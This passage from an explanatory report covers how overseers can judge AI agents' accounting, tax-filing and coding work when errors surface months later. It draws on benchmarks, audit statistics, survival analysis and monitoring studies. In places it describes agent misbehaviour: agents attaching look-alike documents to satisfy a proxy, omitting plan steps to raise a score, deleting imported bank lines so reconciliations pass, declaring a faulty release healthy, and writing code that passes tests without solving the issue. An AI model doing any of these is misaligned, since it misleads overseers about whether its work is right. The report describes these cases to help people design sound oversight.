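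Several of these benchmarks should be read with caution because the companies behind them have commercial interests. Ramp, which helped to build APEX-Accounting, has its own accounting agent, although agent software modelled on Ramp's raised scores by only 1.2 points on average. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, reports in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) that the best of 42 models scored 84.2%. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* quotes a DualEntry co-founder, who concluded from an earlier round that AI needs "system-level controls and validation", which suits a software vendor. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether an agent that failed a reconciliation honestly reported an unexplained difference or invented an entry, which is much worse for an overseer.

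### Checking finished statements

A reviewer can also check whether a company's financial statements agree with each other. For example, the cash at the end of the cash-flow statement should equal the cash on the balance sheet. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) changed one number at a time in the statements of 43 large American companies. A program with 15 fixed rules raised no false alarms but missed 47% of the errors. With 30 rules, it caught all of them but flagged every correct set of statements. The statements were simplified and left out figures that some of the extra rules needed.

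Nine of the 14 language models had the same problem, flagging at least 95% of the correct statements. On Cisco's correct statement, GPT-4.1 added up cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The difference was in current assets that the simplified statement didn't list. All the models used the same checklist, which may have led them to treat the listed items as complete.

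Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes in this test, but some of the altered numbers had telltale decimals in statements otherwise given in whole millions. When Panda rounded those numbers, the model still raised no false alarms but missed 21% of the errors.

Even a perfect check of this kind would pass the $1,200 in miscellaneous income. The false income increases profit and owners' equity by the same amount, and cash agrees with the bank. The statements are consistent with each other, so only the customer or the original invoice could show that the income is false.

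### Why independence matters more than the number of checks

Suppose that each check misses a wrong entry with probability m. If k checks fail independently of each other, they all miss it with probability mᵏ. With m = 20%, three checks together miss only 0.8% of wrong entries. But suppose also that a share s of wrong entries comes from an error in a record that every check relies on, so that none of the checks can detect it. The share missed is then

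s + (1 − s) × mᵏ

If s is 10%, three checks of the same record miss 10.7% of wrong entries. A fourth check of that record lowers this only to 10.1%. If the fourth check instead uses a different record and misses half of all errors, regardless of what the other checks found, the share missed falls to 5.4%.

Repeatedly checking the ledger does not reveal the duplicate chair payment, but comparing the ledger once with the delivery record does. Independent checking may also help explain why false success was rare in Advani's telecom tasks, where customers could test the connection themselves.

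A record stops being independent when the agent can write to it, which can happen unintentionally. Accounting programs often import the bank's transactions into a table beside the ledger and reconcile against that copy. If the agent can delete imported lines, it can remove the customer's $1,200 payment from the table. Both records then show $100,000 and the reconciliation passes, although the bank still holds $101,200. Reconciling the same tables again would not reveal the missing payment. The same problem arises if the agent can edit delivery records or a supplier's account number on file.

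Banks learned from human employees why ledgers need to be checked against independent records. Nick Leeson, a trader at Barings Bank in Singapore, also ran the office that settled and recorded the trades. He hid losses in an account meant for correcting errors. The losses grew to more than £800 million and bankrupted the bank in 1995.

The overseer can use permissions to keep the records separate. A program that the agent doesn't control should fetch the statement directly from the bank, using a login the agent doesn't have. The agent can read the statement and propose an explanation for each difference between it and the ledger, but somebody else should approve any entry made only to remove a difference. Warehouse staff should enter deliveries under their own accounts.

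An agent with permission to make payments can change the bank's record only by moving real money, so the bank statement is still good evidence that a payment took place. Checking whether the company owed the money requires records that the payment didn't create, such as the order and the count of chairs at delivery.

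## Filings and decisions whose errors surface months later

A furniture count in December would reveal the duplicate chair invoice. Suppose nobody does one, and an agent prepares the company's US tax return from an asset register that lists 80 chairs. It deducts $9,600 for them instead of $4,800. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, the company pays $1,008 too little tax. The agent files the return, receives a receipt and correctly records the filing as "accepted".

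This is a case of *delayed ground truth*, meaning the ground truth becomes known only weeks, months or years after the work. Until then, the overseer has only partial feedback.

### The stages of feedback on a tax return

| Stage | Usual timing | What it tests | Would it expose the extra $4,800? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format validation | Seconds to hours | Required fields, a valid taxpayer number | No |
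| Acceptance receipt | A day or two | That the tax agency has the return | No |
| Matching with outside records | Months or longer | Income that someone else also reported | No |
| Query or audit | Mostly within three years | Whatever the examiner asks to see | Yes, if the examiner asks for the delivery record |
| Amendment | Whenever the company finds an error | The company's own second look | Yes, if someone counts the chairs |
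| Penalty | After an audit | Whether the company took reasonable care | The auditor already has |
| End of the challenge period | Usually three years | Nothing | No |

Few tax returns get more than automatic checks. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, accepts most returns as filed, according to its enforcement summary, *Compliance presence*. In fiscal year 2025, it closed 987,460 cases from a program that compares returns with reports from employers and other third parties. These cases added $5.9 billion in tax, about $6,000 per case. The IRS also closed 497,621 audits, in which it recommended another $26.8 billion in tax, about $54,000 per audit.

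The matching program uses independent records, so it works well for wages and other payments that somebody else reports. Nobody sends the IRS a record of how many office chairs a company received, so only an audit or the company itself could find this error.

If the company finds the error before the IRS contacts it, it can file an amended return and pay the $1,008 with interest, normally without a penalty. If an auditor finds the error first, the IRS can add a negligence penalty of 20% of the underpayment, or about $200. An overseer who counts amendments as errors should check what each one changed, because companies also amend returns to claim refunds, and an amendment may correct a customer's late paperwork rather than the agent's mistake.

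### When the period for challenge ends

The IRS usually has three years to assess more tax, counted from the due date or from the filing date if the return was late. For a 2021 return filed on the due date, 18 April 2022, the period ended on 18 April 2025. An amended return generally doesn't restart the period. A notice of deficiency suspends it while the taxpayer decides whether to go to court, and the taxpayer can also agree to extend it. There is no time limit if the taxpayer filed a fraudulent return or none at all.

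The period extends to six years when the omitted income exceeds 25% of the gross income stated in the return, according to Tax Controversy 360's *What are the Time Limits for Assessing Additional Federal Tax* (2021). The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) has a similar 25% test for estate and gift tax returns. But the IRS's web page describes the six-year rule as applying to people who "reported 25% or less" of their income. Someone who stated $100,000 and omitted $30,000 reported 77% of the total, so the page's wording would give a three-year limit when the actual limit is six. An agent that set its follow-up dates from that page would stop watching the return three years too early. The chairs stay under the three-year limit because an excessive deduction is not omitted income.

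When the period ends without a challenge, the company knows that the IRS can no longer ask for the money, but it learns little about whether the return was right. The IRS (2022) reports that it audited 3.8% of 2017 returns from corporations with $10 million to $50 million in assets. Suppose that 10% of such returns contain a serious error, and that audits are random and find every error. Among the returns that nobody challenged, 9.7% would still be wrong. For corporations with at least $20 billion in assets, the audit rate was 56.5%, and the same calculation gives 4.6%. The lack of a challenge is therefore much better evidence that a return was right for a giant corporation than for a small company. Real audits are not random, and checking mostly suspicious returns creates another bias.

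### Securities filings and suspicious-activity reports

When a company listed in the United States files its annual report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the filing system, EDGAR, checks the format and accepts or suspends the submission. Acceptance does not mean that anyone at the SEC has read the report. The law requires SEC staff to review each listed company's reports at least once every three years, so their first question may come long after the agent has moved on. Staff send questions in a comment letter, and the company may respond by amending the report or restating its accounts. The SEC later publishes the letters and replies, so an overseer can also learn from other companies' mistakes.

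The SEC generally has five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty, and ten years to recover the profits of a knowing fraud. Investors who allege fraud must sue within two years of discovering it and no more than five years after it happened. An overseer who wants to know the full outcome of an annual report may therefore have to keep the agent's working papers for ten years.

Filers of suspicious-activity reports may never learn whether their suspicions were right. American banks must send these reports to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, generally within 30 days of detecting a suspicious transaction, or 60 days if they can't identify a suspect. The filing system checks the fields and returns an acknowledgement. Investigators may search the report years later and combine it with others, but they have no general duty to tell the bank what came of it.

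The bank can't ask the customer either, because the law forbids it to reveal that it filed a report. This also prevents a complaint that might have exposed a mistake. Investigators may ask the bank for supporting documents, but this shows only that someone found the report relevant. A bank can face a heavy fine for failing to report but has legal protection when it reports an innocent customer, so an agent that learned only from these signals would learn to report too much. To find out whether its reports are sound, a bank has to have its own investigators re-examine some of them, along with some cases it did not report.

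### What executives say about AI errors

Nobody publishes a rate of AI errors in company filings, but surveys give some idea of how many organisations have found them. Workiva, which sells financial-reporting software, published one such survey in an August press release, *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026). In it, 26% of executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. Workiva polled 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals on four continents, 847 of them top executives, and 367 institutional investors.

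The 26% is a share of executives, not of filings. If all 847 answered the question, it represents about 220 people, some of whom may work for the same company. The errors they had in mind may range from a wrong date in a board paper to a misstated profit. Their answers also depend on how carefully their companies check, because an executive whose company never audits its AI output has no errors to report. And Workiva gains customers if companies worry about such errors.

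Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports that 45% of the same executives were very confident and 39% somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output in an annual report without human review. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* adds that the combined share was lower among practitioners, at 76%, and that 47% of investors actively look for AI errors in disclosures. Workiva collected the answers in May, so the executives could count only errors found by then, and mistakes in that spring's annual reports had had little time to surface.

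### Why recent work looks too good

Suppose a company makes 1,000 filings at the start of each month. Regulators challenge 6% of each batch, or 60 filings, at a rate of five a month over the next 12 months.

At the end of December, the January batch has had 12 months and all 60 of its challenges. The February batch has had 11 months and 55 challenges, and so on down to the December batch, which has had one month and five challenges. The total is

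5 + 10 + 15 + … + 60 = 5 × (12 × 13)/2 = 390

The company has made 12,000 filings and received 390 challenges so far, an observed rate of 3.25%. The true rate is 6%, so another 330 challenges are still to come.

Delays in finding errors can make a new agent look much better than the people it replaced. Suppose clerks made the filings from January to June and an agent made them from July to December, both with a true error rate of 6%. By the end of the year, regulators have challenged 285 of the clerks' 6,000 filings (4.75%) and 105 of the agent's 6,000 (1.75%). The agent seems to make about a third as many errors only because regulators have had less time to challenge its filings. Code has the same problem, since a faulty change may not be fixed until months later.

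IRS audit rates show the effect, though they measure the share of returns examined, not the share found wrong. In September 2021, the IRS had audited 2.0% of 2019 returns with incomes above $10 million. By May 2022, it had audited 8.7%. The rate for people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, was 0.8% on both dates, so the ratio between the two groups' rates rose from 2.5 to 11. The agency starts some audits of tax credits quickly so that it can pay refunds, but it usually starts auditing rich or complicated taxpayers more than a year after they file. When errors surface at different speeds, an early snapshot can give a wrong picture of both the rate in each group and the difference between groups.

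### Comparing filings of the same age

The simplest remedy is to track every filing for the same length of time. In the example, the overseer could leave out filings less than three months old and, for the rest, count only challenges that came within three months of filing. The rate is then 1.5% for both the clerks and the agent.

The IRS made a similar correction to its own statistics. It used to divide the audits closed in one year by the returns filed in the previous calendar year, according to its *Examination coverage and recommended additional tax after examination*. This mixed returns of different ages, and the rate became less accurate as staff numbers fell and filings grew. Since the 2019 edition of its data book, the IRS has compared returns and audits for the same tax year. It treats a year's rate as final only once the normal period for new audits has closed, according to its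 *Examination coverage rates in the 2022 Data Book*. In the fiscal 2025 data, the latest tax year to meet that condition was 2021.

Comparing filings of the same age is fair, but a three-month window misses errors that surface later. If the clerks mostly mistyped figures and the agent mostly misreads tax rules, the agent's errors may take longer to appear. The agent could then show fewer errors than the clerks at three months but more at twelve.

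*Kaplan–Meier estimation*, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958 for studies that end before every patient has died or every machine part has failed, uses all the filings without treating the newest as successes. A filing whose follow-up is incomplete is called *censored*. For each month of age, the method looks only at filings that have reached that age without a challenge, and works out what share passed through the month unchallenged. It then multiplies these shares:

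S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

S(t) is the estimated share of filings still unchallenged after t months. For each month i, nᵢ is the number of filings under observation and dᵢ is the number of challenges among them.

| Month after filing | Filings under observation (n) | Challenged in that month (d) | Estimated share still unchallenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 60 | 99.5% |
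| 2 | 10,945 | 55 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 9,900 | 50 | 98.5% |
| … | … | … | … |
| 12 | 945 | 5 | 94.0% |

The second row leaves out the December batch, which has not yet had a second month, and the 55 filings from the other batches that regulators challenged in their first month. After the twelfth row, the estimate is that 94% of filings go unchallenged, which matches the true challenge rate of 6%.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.2% to 6.8%. If all 12,000 filings had been followed for a full year, it would be about 5.6% to 6.4%. A third of the variance comes from the last month, where the estimate depends entirely on the January batch. The method also can't estimate beyond the age of the oldest filing. In the example, the agent has only six months of data, so the overseer can compare it with the clerks at six months (3% for each) but not at twelve.

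Kaplan–Meier estimation assumes that newer filings will fail at the same rates as older ones did at the same ages. This is wrong if the agent has changed or the regulator has sped up its reviews, so the overseer should estimate error rates separately for each version of the agent. If the company withdraws a filing because it looks wrong, the overseer should count the withdrawal as an error or report it as a separate outcome. Treating the filing as censored would make the estimated error rate too low, because filings withdrawn for this reason are more likely to contain errors than the ones that remain.

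### Using proxies while waiting

An overseer who can't wait a year for challenges needs an earlier signal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 filings lack a supporting document, and regulators later challenge 40 of those 100 (40%) but only 20 of the other 900 (about 2%). A missing document is then a useful proxy for a later challenge. The overseer can establish this only with filings old enough to have known outcomes.

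A proxy that predicts the outcome well may still be a bad target. If the overseer tells the agent that every filing must have a supporting document, the agent may find the right documents and correct the figures. It may also attach similar documents instead, as some of the agents in Guo and colleagues' tests did when they couldn't read the right file. The number of missing documents would fall to zero in both cases, but only the corrections would reduce challenges. To judge a change in the agent by a proxy, the overseer needs evidence that when such changes improve the proxy, they also improve the outcome.

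For example, patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the irregular beats. In a large trial around 1990, the drugs suppressed the beats, but more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

Acting on a proxy can also destroy the evidence that it works. Suppose clerks correct all 100 filings with missing documents before sending them, and regulators challenge none of these but still bring 20 challenges against the other 900. In the new data, a missing document seems to mark the safest filings, and a model trained on that data would learn to ignore it. The clerks can prevent this by recording what was wrong with each filing before they correct it. The overseer then counts their finding as the outcome, even though no regulator saw the error.

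Proxies also lose accuracy over time, which researchers call *drift*. Let X be everything visible when the agent files, and Y whether the filing turns out to be wrong. If the company expands into a new country, the mix of filings, P(X), changes, and a program can detect this at once. If a tax threshold changes and the agent keeps using the old one, P(Y|X), the chance of an error given what is visible, rises. The filings look the same as before, so a program can't detect this change from the filings alone.

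### A test of monitoring without outcomes

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, April 2026) examines how much a monitor of fraud-detection models can detect before any outcomes arrive. It proposes seven kinds of proxy but tests only three.

| Proxy | What it can miss | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's scores | Errors that leave the scores the same | Tested |
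| Change in the input data | Errors that leave the inputs the same | Tested |
| Change in the model's uncertainty | Confident mistakes | Tested |
| Disagreement between models | Mistakes that all the models share | Proposed |
| Complaints, overrides and review rates | Errors nobody has noticed yet | Proposed |
| Extrapolation from early outcomes | A change in how fast outcomes arrive | Proposed |
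| Approximate labels from other sources | Errors in those labels | Proposed |

Solozobov divided 590,540 online card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, into 30-day windows. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first window and ran the monitors on the next five without the labels that marked transactions as fraudulent. Adding noise to three of the inputs set off the monitors in all five windows, with or without changes to the fraud labels. When Solozobov changed only the labels, relabelling more and more frauds as legitimate, the monitors detected nothing in any window.

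The monitors' measure of input change was more than 50 times the alarm threshold, so the test doesn't show whether they would detect a small change. When only the labels changed, the monitors received the same data as when nothing had changed, so they could not have detected the difference, which is a known mathematical limit. These three monitors would also show nothing unusual for the agent with the outdated tax threshold, and only real outcomes or a check of some filings would reveal the problem.

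Solozobov also proposes a score for whether an overseer still has enough evidence to make decisions:

S = A × (0.2C + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.2P)

C is the share of decisions with known outcomes, and F measures how recent those outcomes are. F equals e^(−0.02t), where t is the age in days of the latest confirmed outcomes, so it drops to 0.55 after 30 days. R is the model's reliability, and P is how closely the current data resemble the comparison data. A lowers the whole score if C or R is too low.

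In a simulation without drift, the score S fell below 0.5, which Solozobov treats as insufficient, after about 32 days. Solozobov therefore suggests checking some outcomes at least every 30 days instead of waiting the 120 to 180 days that payment companies often need for full results. But this interval depends largely on the weights and decay rate Solozobov chose, and on a weak model that started close to the minimum for R. The right interval could be quite different for loans, where a default may take 12 to 36 months to appear. Solozobov does not specify what an overseer should do at each score, and did not test whether acting on the score leads to better decisions.

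*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations monitor and audit AI in use. Many proposed a design or built a prototype, but fewer tested one in realistic conditions or over a long period.

### Forecasts recorded before the outcome

Another approach is to record a forecast when the agent does the work and check it once the outcome is known. *From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) describes RouteCast, a system that does this for business strategies. A language model proposes a plan and extracts facts about it. Ordinary code then calculates a score using only evidence available at that date, and the model can't overwrite the result. Freezing the score matters because people who know an outcome tend to think it was predictable all along.

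The July 2026 paper tests RouteCast only on past cases. Manchuliantsau reconstructed early descriptions of 26 startups from 2012 to 2014 and scored the 21 with clear results (6 successes and 15 failures).

| Method | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| RouteCast | 0.756 | 0.471 to 0.980 |
| Simple fixed formula | 0.700 | 0.406 to 0.948 |
| LLM judge without company names | 0.678 | 0.419 to 0.897 |
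| LLM judge with company names | 0.761 | 0.515 to 0.944 |

The 6 successes and 15 failures form only 90 success-failure pairs to rank. RouteCast ranked 68 of them correctly, and the simple formula ranked 63. RouteCast's interval includes 0.5, so it may be no better than guessing. Manchuliantsau, who is developing a commercial version, also acknowledges that the companies were not cleanly separate from those used in earlier development. Splitting each plan into steps, each with its own probability, brought no detectable improvement.

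The judge given company names did better than the one without them, perhaps because it recognised startups that later became famous. Similarly, if an overseer tested a model on old filings, the model might appear to predict a restatement that was already in its training data. A fair test therefore needs filings whose results came after the model's training.

Manchuliantsau also found a way to raise a score without improving the plan. RouteCast scores a two-step plan as −c₁ + p₁(−c₂ + p₂V), where c is a step's cost, p is its chance of success and V is the final value. If both steps cost 10 and have a 50% chance of success, and V is 100, the plan scores 10. If the model leaves out the second step, the score rises to 40 because that step's cost and risk are no longer counted. A filing agent could raise its score in the same way by omitting a doubtful item from its own list of risks. A program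 can partly guard against this by checking the list against the items that every such filing should cover.

As a next test, Manchuliantsau proposes recording forecasts for new cases, defining success in advance, and checking the results after periods such as 30, 90 and 180 days. The test would also measure whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, which the ranking of 21 old startups can't show.

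## What happens to agents' code after it is accepted

Software projects record every change to their code, so an overseer can follow an agent's work for months after it is accepted, without waiting for a regulator. An agent submits its edits as a *pull request*, a proposed change that other people can comment on. The project's *maintainers* decide what goes into it, and if they accept the change, they *merge* it into the main version of the code.

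Suppose the company that paid twice for its chairs asks a coding agent to make its accounting software ignore hyphens when comparing invoice numbers. The agent fixes the comparison on the screen where clerks type in invoices, but not the same comparison in a separate program that imports suppliers' electronic invoices. If INV2207 arrives electronically, the company will still pay twice.

| Signal | Usual timing | What it shows | Why it could miss the import program |
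|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Minutes | The code does what the tests check | Nobody wrote a test for imported invoices |
| Review | Minutes to days | A reader found no serious problem in the edits | The program is not among the edited files |
| Merge | Hours to weeks | Someone with authority accepted the change | The maintainer relied on the tests and the review |
| Later fix | Days to months | Someone found a fault and repaired it | Nobody has noticed the fault |
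| Reversal | Days to months | The project removed the change | The rest of the change works |
| Production failure | Whenever the faulty code runs | The software went wrong in real use | A duplicate payment raises no error |

### What a merge shows

Projects accept most of the code that agents offer. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 changes that five coding agents submitted to public projects. The projects merged 71.5% of them, with rates ranging from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI Codex. They merged 84% of documentation changes but 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. Each failed automated check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%.

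Merge rates are a poor way to rank agents, because many rejections have little to do with the code. Of 600 rejected changes that Ehsani and colleagues sampled, 228 had received no meaningful human response, 142 duplicated existing work, and 99 failed the project's automated checks. Reviewers had found the code wrong or incomplete in only 34. An accepted change may also owe its success to reviewers. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) points out that they may ask for corrections, or make their own, before the merge.

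There is often no sign that a person read the agents' code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agents' and people's changes in the same projects. About 71% of the agents' changes had a recorded review, but in 58% of those the only reviewers were AI agents. So only about 30% of all the agents' changes had a recorded human review, although maintainers can read a change without commenting on it.

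### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passes the tests

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. Four active maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, along with 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which changes were AI-written.

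The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test-based scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

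Some of the rejected changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or did not solve the issue. These faults have very different consequences for an overseer, since untidy code makes later work harder, while code that doesn't solve the issue is a false success that the tests missed. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many more of the failures involved only code quality.

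METR stresses that each agent had one attempt and no chance to revise its code after a review. Human developers normally get comments and try again, so the study doesn't show that the agents were unable to write acceptable code. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human changes. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models might do better.

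The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human changes. The true human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so a model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% could have an adjusted score from 43% to 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. METR's finding that acceptance is improving more slowly than test scores is even weaker, because it is no longer statistically significant when only the leading models of each period are included.

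### Stricter tests of mergeable code

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, designed the FrontierCode benchmark to grade code by the maintainers' standards. According to the company's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers defined what "mergeable" means in their own projects and spent about 40 hours on each task.

Some of their criteria are blocking, and a solution scores zero if it fails any of them. Other solutions get a weighted score for the criteria they meet. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the previous version averaged five runs of each task and reported the share of outright passes separately. A score of 45% therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45% of a model's changes.

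Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the highest in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

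The new version puts more weight on requirements that a careful developer would infer without being told, such as finding and fixing the same bug in a related part of the code. The agent failed to do this with the invoice import program, but its work would pass a test written only from the request.

The benchmark also shows that human review misses problems. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition's checks often found unhandled cases in the merged code, and in one project an AI agent found a security vulnerability. Cognition may have altered some solutions for other reasons, so a difference does not necessarily mean the merged code was faulty.

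### Faults already present at the merge

Developers can also search new code for known kinds of fault without running it, which is called *static analysis*. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) did this for 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents had written in Python. They ran the analysis program SonarQube on each project just before and after the merge, and counted the new problems.

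By their counts, 190 of the 1,210 fixes (16%) introduced at least one problem. Of the 1,190 new problems, 1,059 were "code smells", such as duplicated text or overly complicated functions, which make later work harder but don't necessarily cause failures. Another 83 were pieces of security-sensitive code that someone should check. The remaining 48 were bugs, and SonarQube put 41 of those in its most severe class. A few changes can dominate such totals, and one change by the agent Cursor accounted for 233 problems.

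Cynthia and colleagues had no comparable human fixes, so their figures don't show whether agents introduce more problems than people do. The analysis also can't show whether a fix resolved the original bug. In the invoice example, SonarQube could report no problems in the new code, because nothing in that code refers to the import program.

### Fixes in the first month

A later fix is better evidence of a fault because somebody had a reason to make it. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, a study from September, measured how often merged changes needed one. To find candidates, a program searched for later changes that met four conditions:

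1. The project merged the later change within 30 days of the original.
2. The dataset classified the later change as a fix.
3. The two changes edited at least one file in common.
4. At least one shared file was more than routine material, such as a list of changes or generated code.

Many candidates were repairs to something else in the same file, so the researchers checked what each one fixed. Two of them independently labelled 50 pairs of changes and agreed on 45. They used those 45 to develop the instructions for an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which labelled the other pairs. One researcher then checked a fresh sample of 100 pairs and agreed with 54 of the 60 that the judge had labelled as direct fixes. The judge was equally precise for agents' and people's changes.

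| Merged changes | Number | With a candidate fix | With a verified fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, all with 30 days of follow-up | 4,505 | 22.9% | 4.5% |
| Agents, same period as the human changes | 2,012 | 20.9% | 3.68% |
| Humans | 4,063 | 14.7% | 2.34% |

Of the agent changes that had a candidate fix, only about a fifth had a verified one. An overseer who counted every later fix to the same file as a correction of the agent's work would therefore greatly overestimate how often that work was faulty.

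Within the same project, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This comparison uses only the period when both groups made changes, because the 4.5% includes later months with no human changes. In both groups, half of the fixes found within 30 days came in the first week.

The rates are probably too low because the search would miss repairs made after 30 days, as part of a larger update, or in a different file. If the company later corrected the import program, for example, the search wouldn't connect that correction to the agent's change. The judge's precision also doesn't measure how many real fixes it overlooked.

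The agents are old as well. Their changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also looked for warning signs at the time of the merge. Among changes in the same project that touched the same number of files, a change with ten times as many commits (saved steps of work) had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix later. An agent that needed many attempts to get a change accepted may have left something unfinished.

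### How long agents' lines last

Another measure is how long the code stays as the agent wrote it. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged changes in 215 projects until the end of 2025. They used Kaplan–Meier estimation, the method described for filings, and a model that compares agents' and people's lines within the same project. By then, developers or agents had altered or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones. The model gave a *hazard ratio* of 0.83, meaning that the agents' remaining lines were changed at 83% of the rate for human lines of the same age.

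These figures give every merged change the same weight, however long it is. Rahman and colleagues explain why with an example of 100 changes. One adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody touches. The reformatting modifies 91% of the lines but only 1% of the changes. When they weighted every line equally in the real data, the hazard ratio was 0.91 and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

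The advantage also took time to appear. The agents' lines changed at the same rate as human ones in the first two weeks, and the gap was largest after 90 days. The advantage came mainly from Copilot and Codex, while Devin's code changed about as often as human code.

According to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, an earlier version of this study, by Rahman and Shihab, found that agents' code was modified less often but that the modifications were more often corrective. The revised version gives little support to the second finding. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the later commits that modified agents' code and 32.5% of those that modified human code, a difference that could be due to chance. These categories are rough because they depend on keywords in the commit messages. When the search also matched parts of words, the security keyword "auth" matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to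 their commits, and the share classified as testing and security work rose from 3.9% to 29.7%.

A changed line is weak evidence of a fault. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, followed 32.5 million lines in 120 projects, regardless of who wrote them. In one large sample, about a quarter of the lines disappeared with their whole file or in a large deletion, probably because of a decision about a feature. Small local edits changed or removed another fifth. Moving code can also look like changing it. When Gurov counted moved and rewritten lines as deleted, the median life of a line fell from 3.0 years to 1.3. Rahman and colleagues' method also counts a moved block as modified, although they expect this to affect both groups alike.

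Agents' changes can need more fixes than human changes even if their lines last as long. If someone repairs two lines of a 300-line change, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study counts that as a full fix, but more than 99% of the lines survive. The fix matters more to an overseer who wants to know whether the work was right. Line survival is more useful for estimating how much of the code will need rewriting.

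### Reversals and production failures

A *revert* removes a change that the project had already merged. It is a clearer signal than an edited line because somebody decided the project was better off without the change. But the reason for a revert may be a conflict with other work or a postponed release, and many faults never lead to a revert because a small repair is easier. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Kraishan in which projects reverted Devin's changes more often than people's, although no agent's code needed more follow-up commits than human code.

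Companies that run their own software can also measure the *change failure rate*, the share of releases that cause a failure in use. This measures the outcome more directly than anything in the repository, which records crashes only if someone writes about them. But a release may contain 20 changes by different people and agents, so someone has to find out which change caused the failure. The measure also depends on what the company monitors. For example, the Anthropic agent that declared a faulty release healthy had searched for only one type of error.

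### When nobody reports a fault

Faulty code can go unfixed for years if few people use it. Many of the bugs that Cynthia and colleagues found were calls to a function with the wrong number of arguments. In Python, such a call fails only when that line runs. If the line handles a case that comes up once a year, the bug may go unnoticed until then.

Let p be the share of changes that contain a fault, λ the number of times a month that a faulty change goes wrong, and q the chance that someone notices a given failure and has it fixed. If failures happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance that a faulty change has had no fix after t months is e^(−λqt). The share of faulty changes among those without a fix is then

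p × e^(−λqt) / (p × e^(−λqt) + 1 − p)

Suppose 10% of changes are faulty and one failure in ten leads to a fix. If a faulty change fails 20 times a month, a month without a fix lowers the chance that a change is faulty from 10% to 1.5%. If it fails once a year, the chance falls only to 9.9%, so the overseer learns almost nothing from that month.

Heavy use doesn't help if nobody notices the failures. The import program might process hundreds of invoices a day, but few people complain about double payments, so q is close to zero. The overseer can record how often the new code runs and can also test it. Sending two copies of an invoice, one with the hyphen and one without, through the import program in a test system would reveal the fault in minutes.

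### Agents that fix their own work

Agents also write most of the fixes to their own code. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study, the same agent opened 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes to agents' changes, people opened 27.4%, and other agents opened the rest. An overseer who counted only human repairs would miss most of the evidence that the original code was faulty.

"The same agent" here means the same product, such as Copilot. The data show who opened each fix but not who found the fault, so the agents may not have noticed their own mistakes. Copilot opened 95% of the fixes to its own changes, but Rahman and colleagues explain that its coding agent works on issues that a developer assigns to it. In many cases, a person may have found the problem and asked Copilot to fix it.

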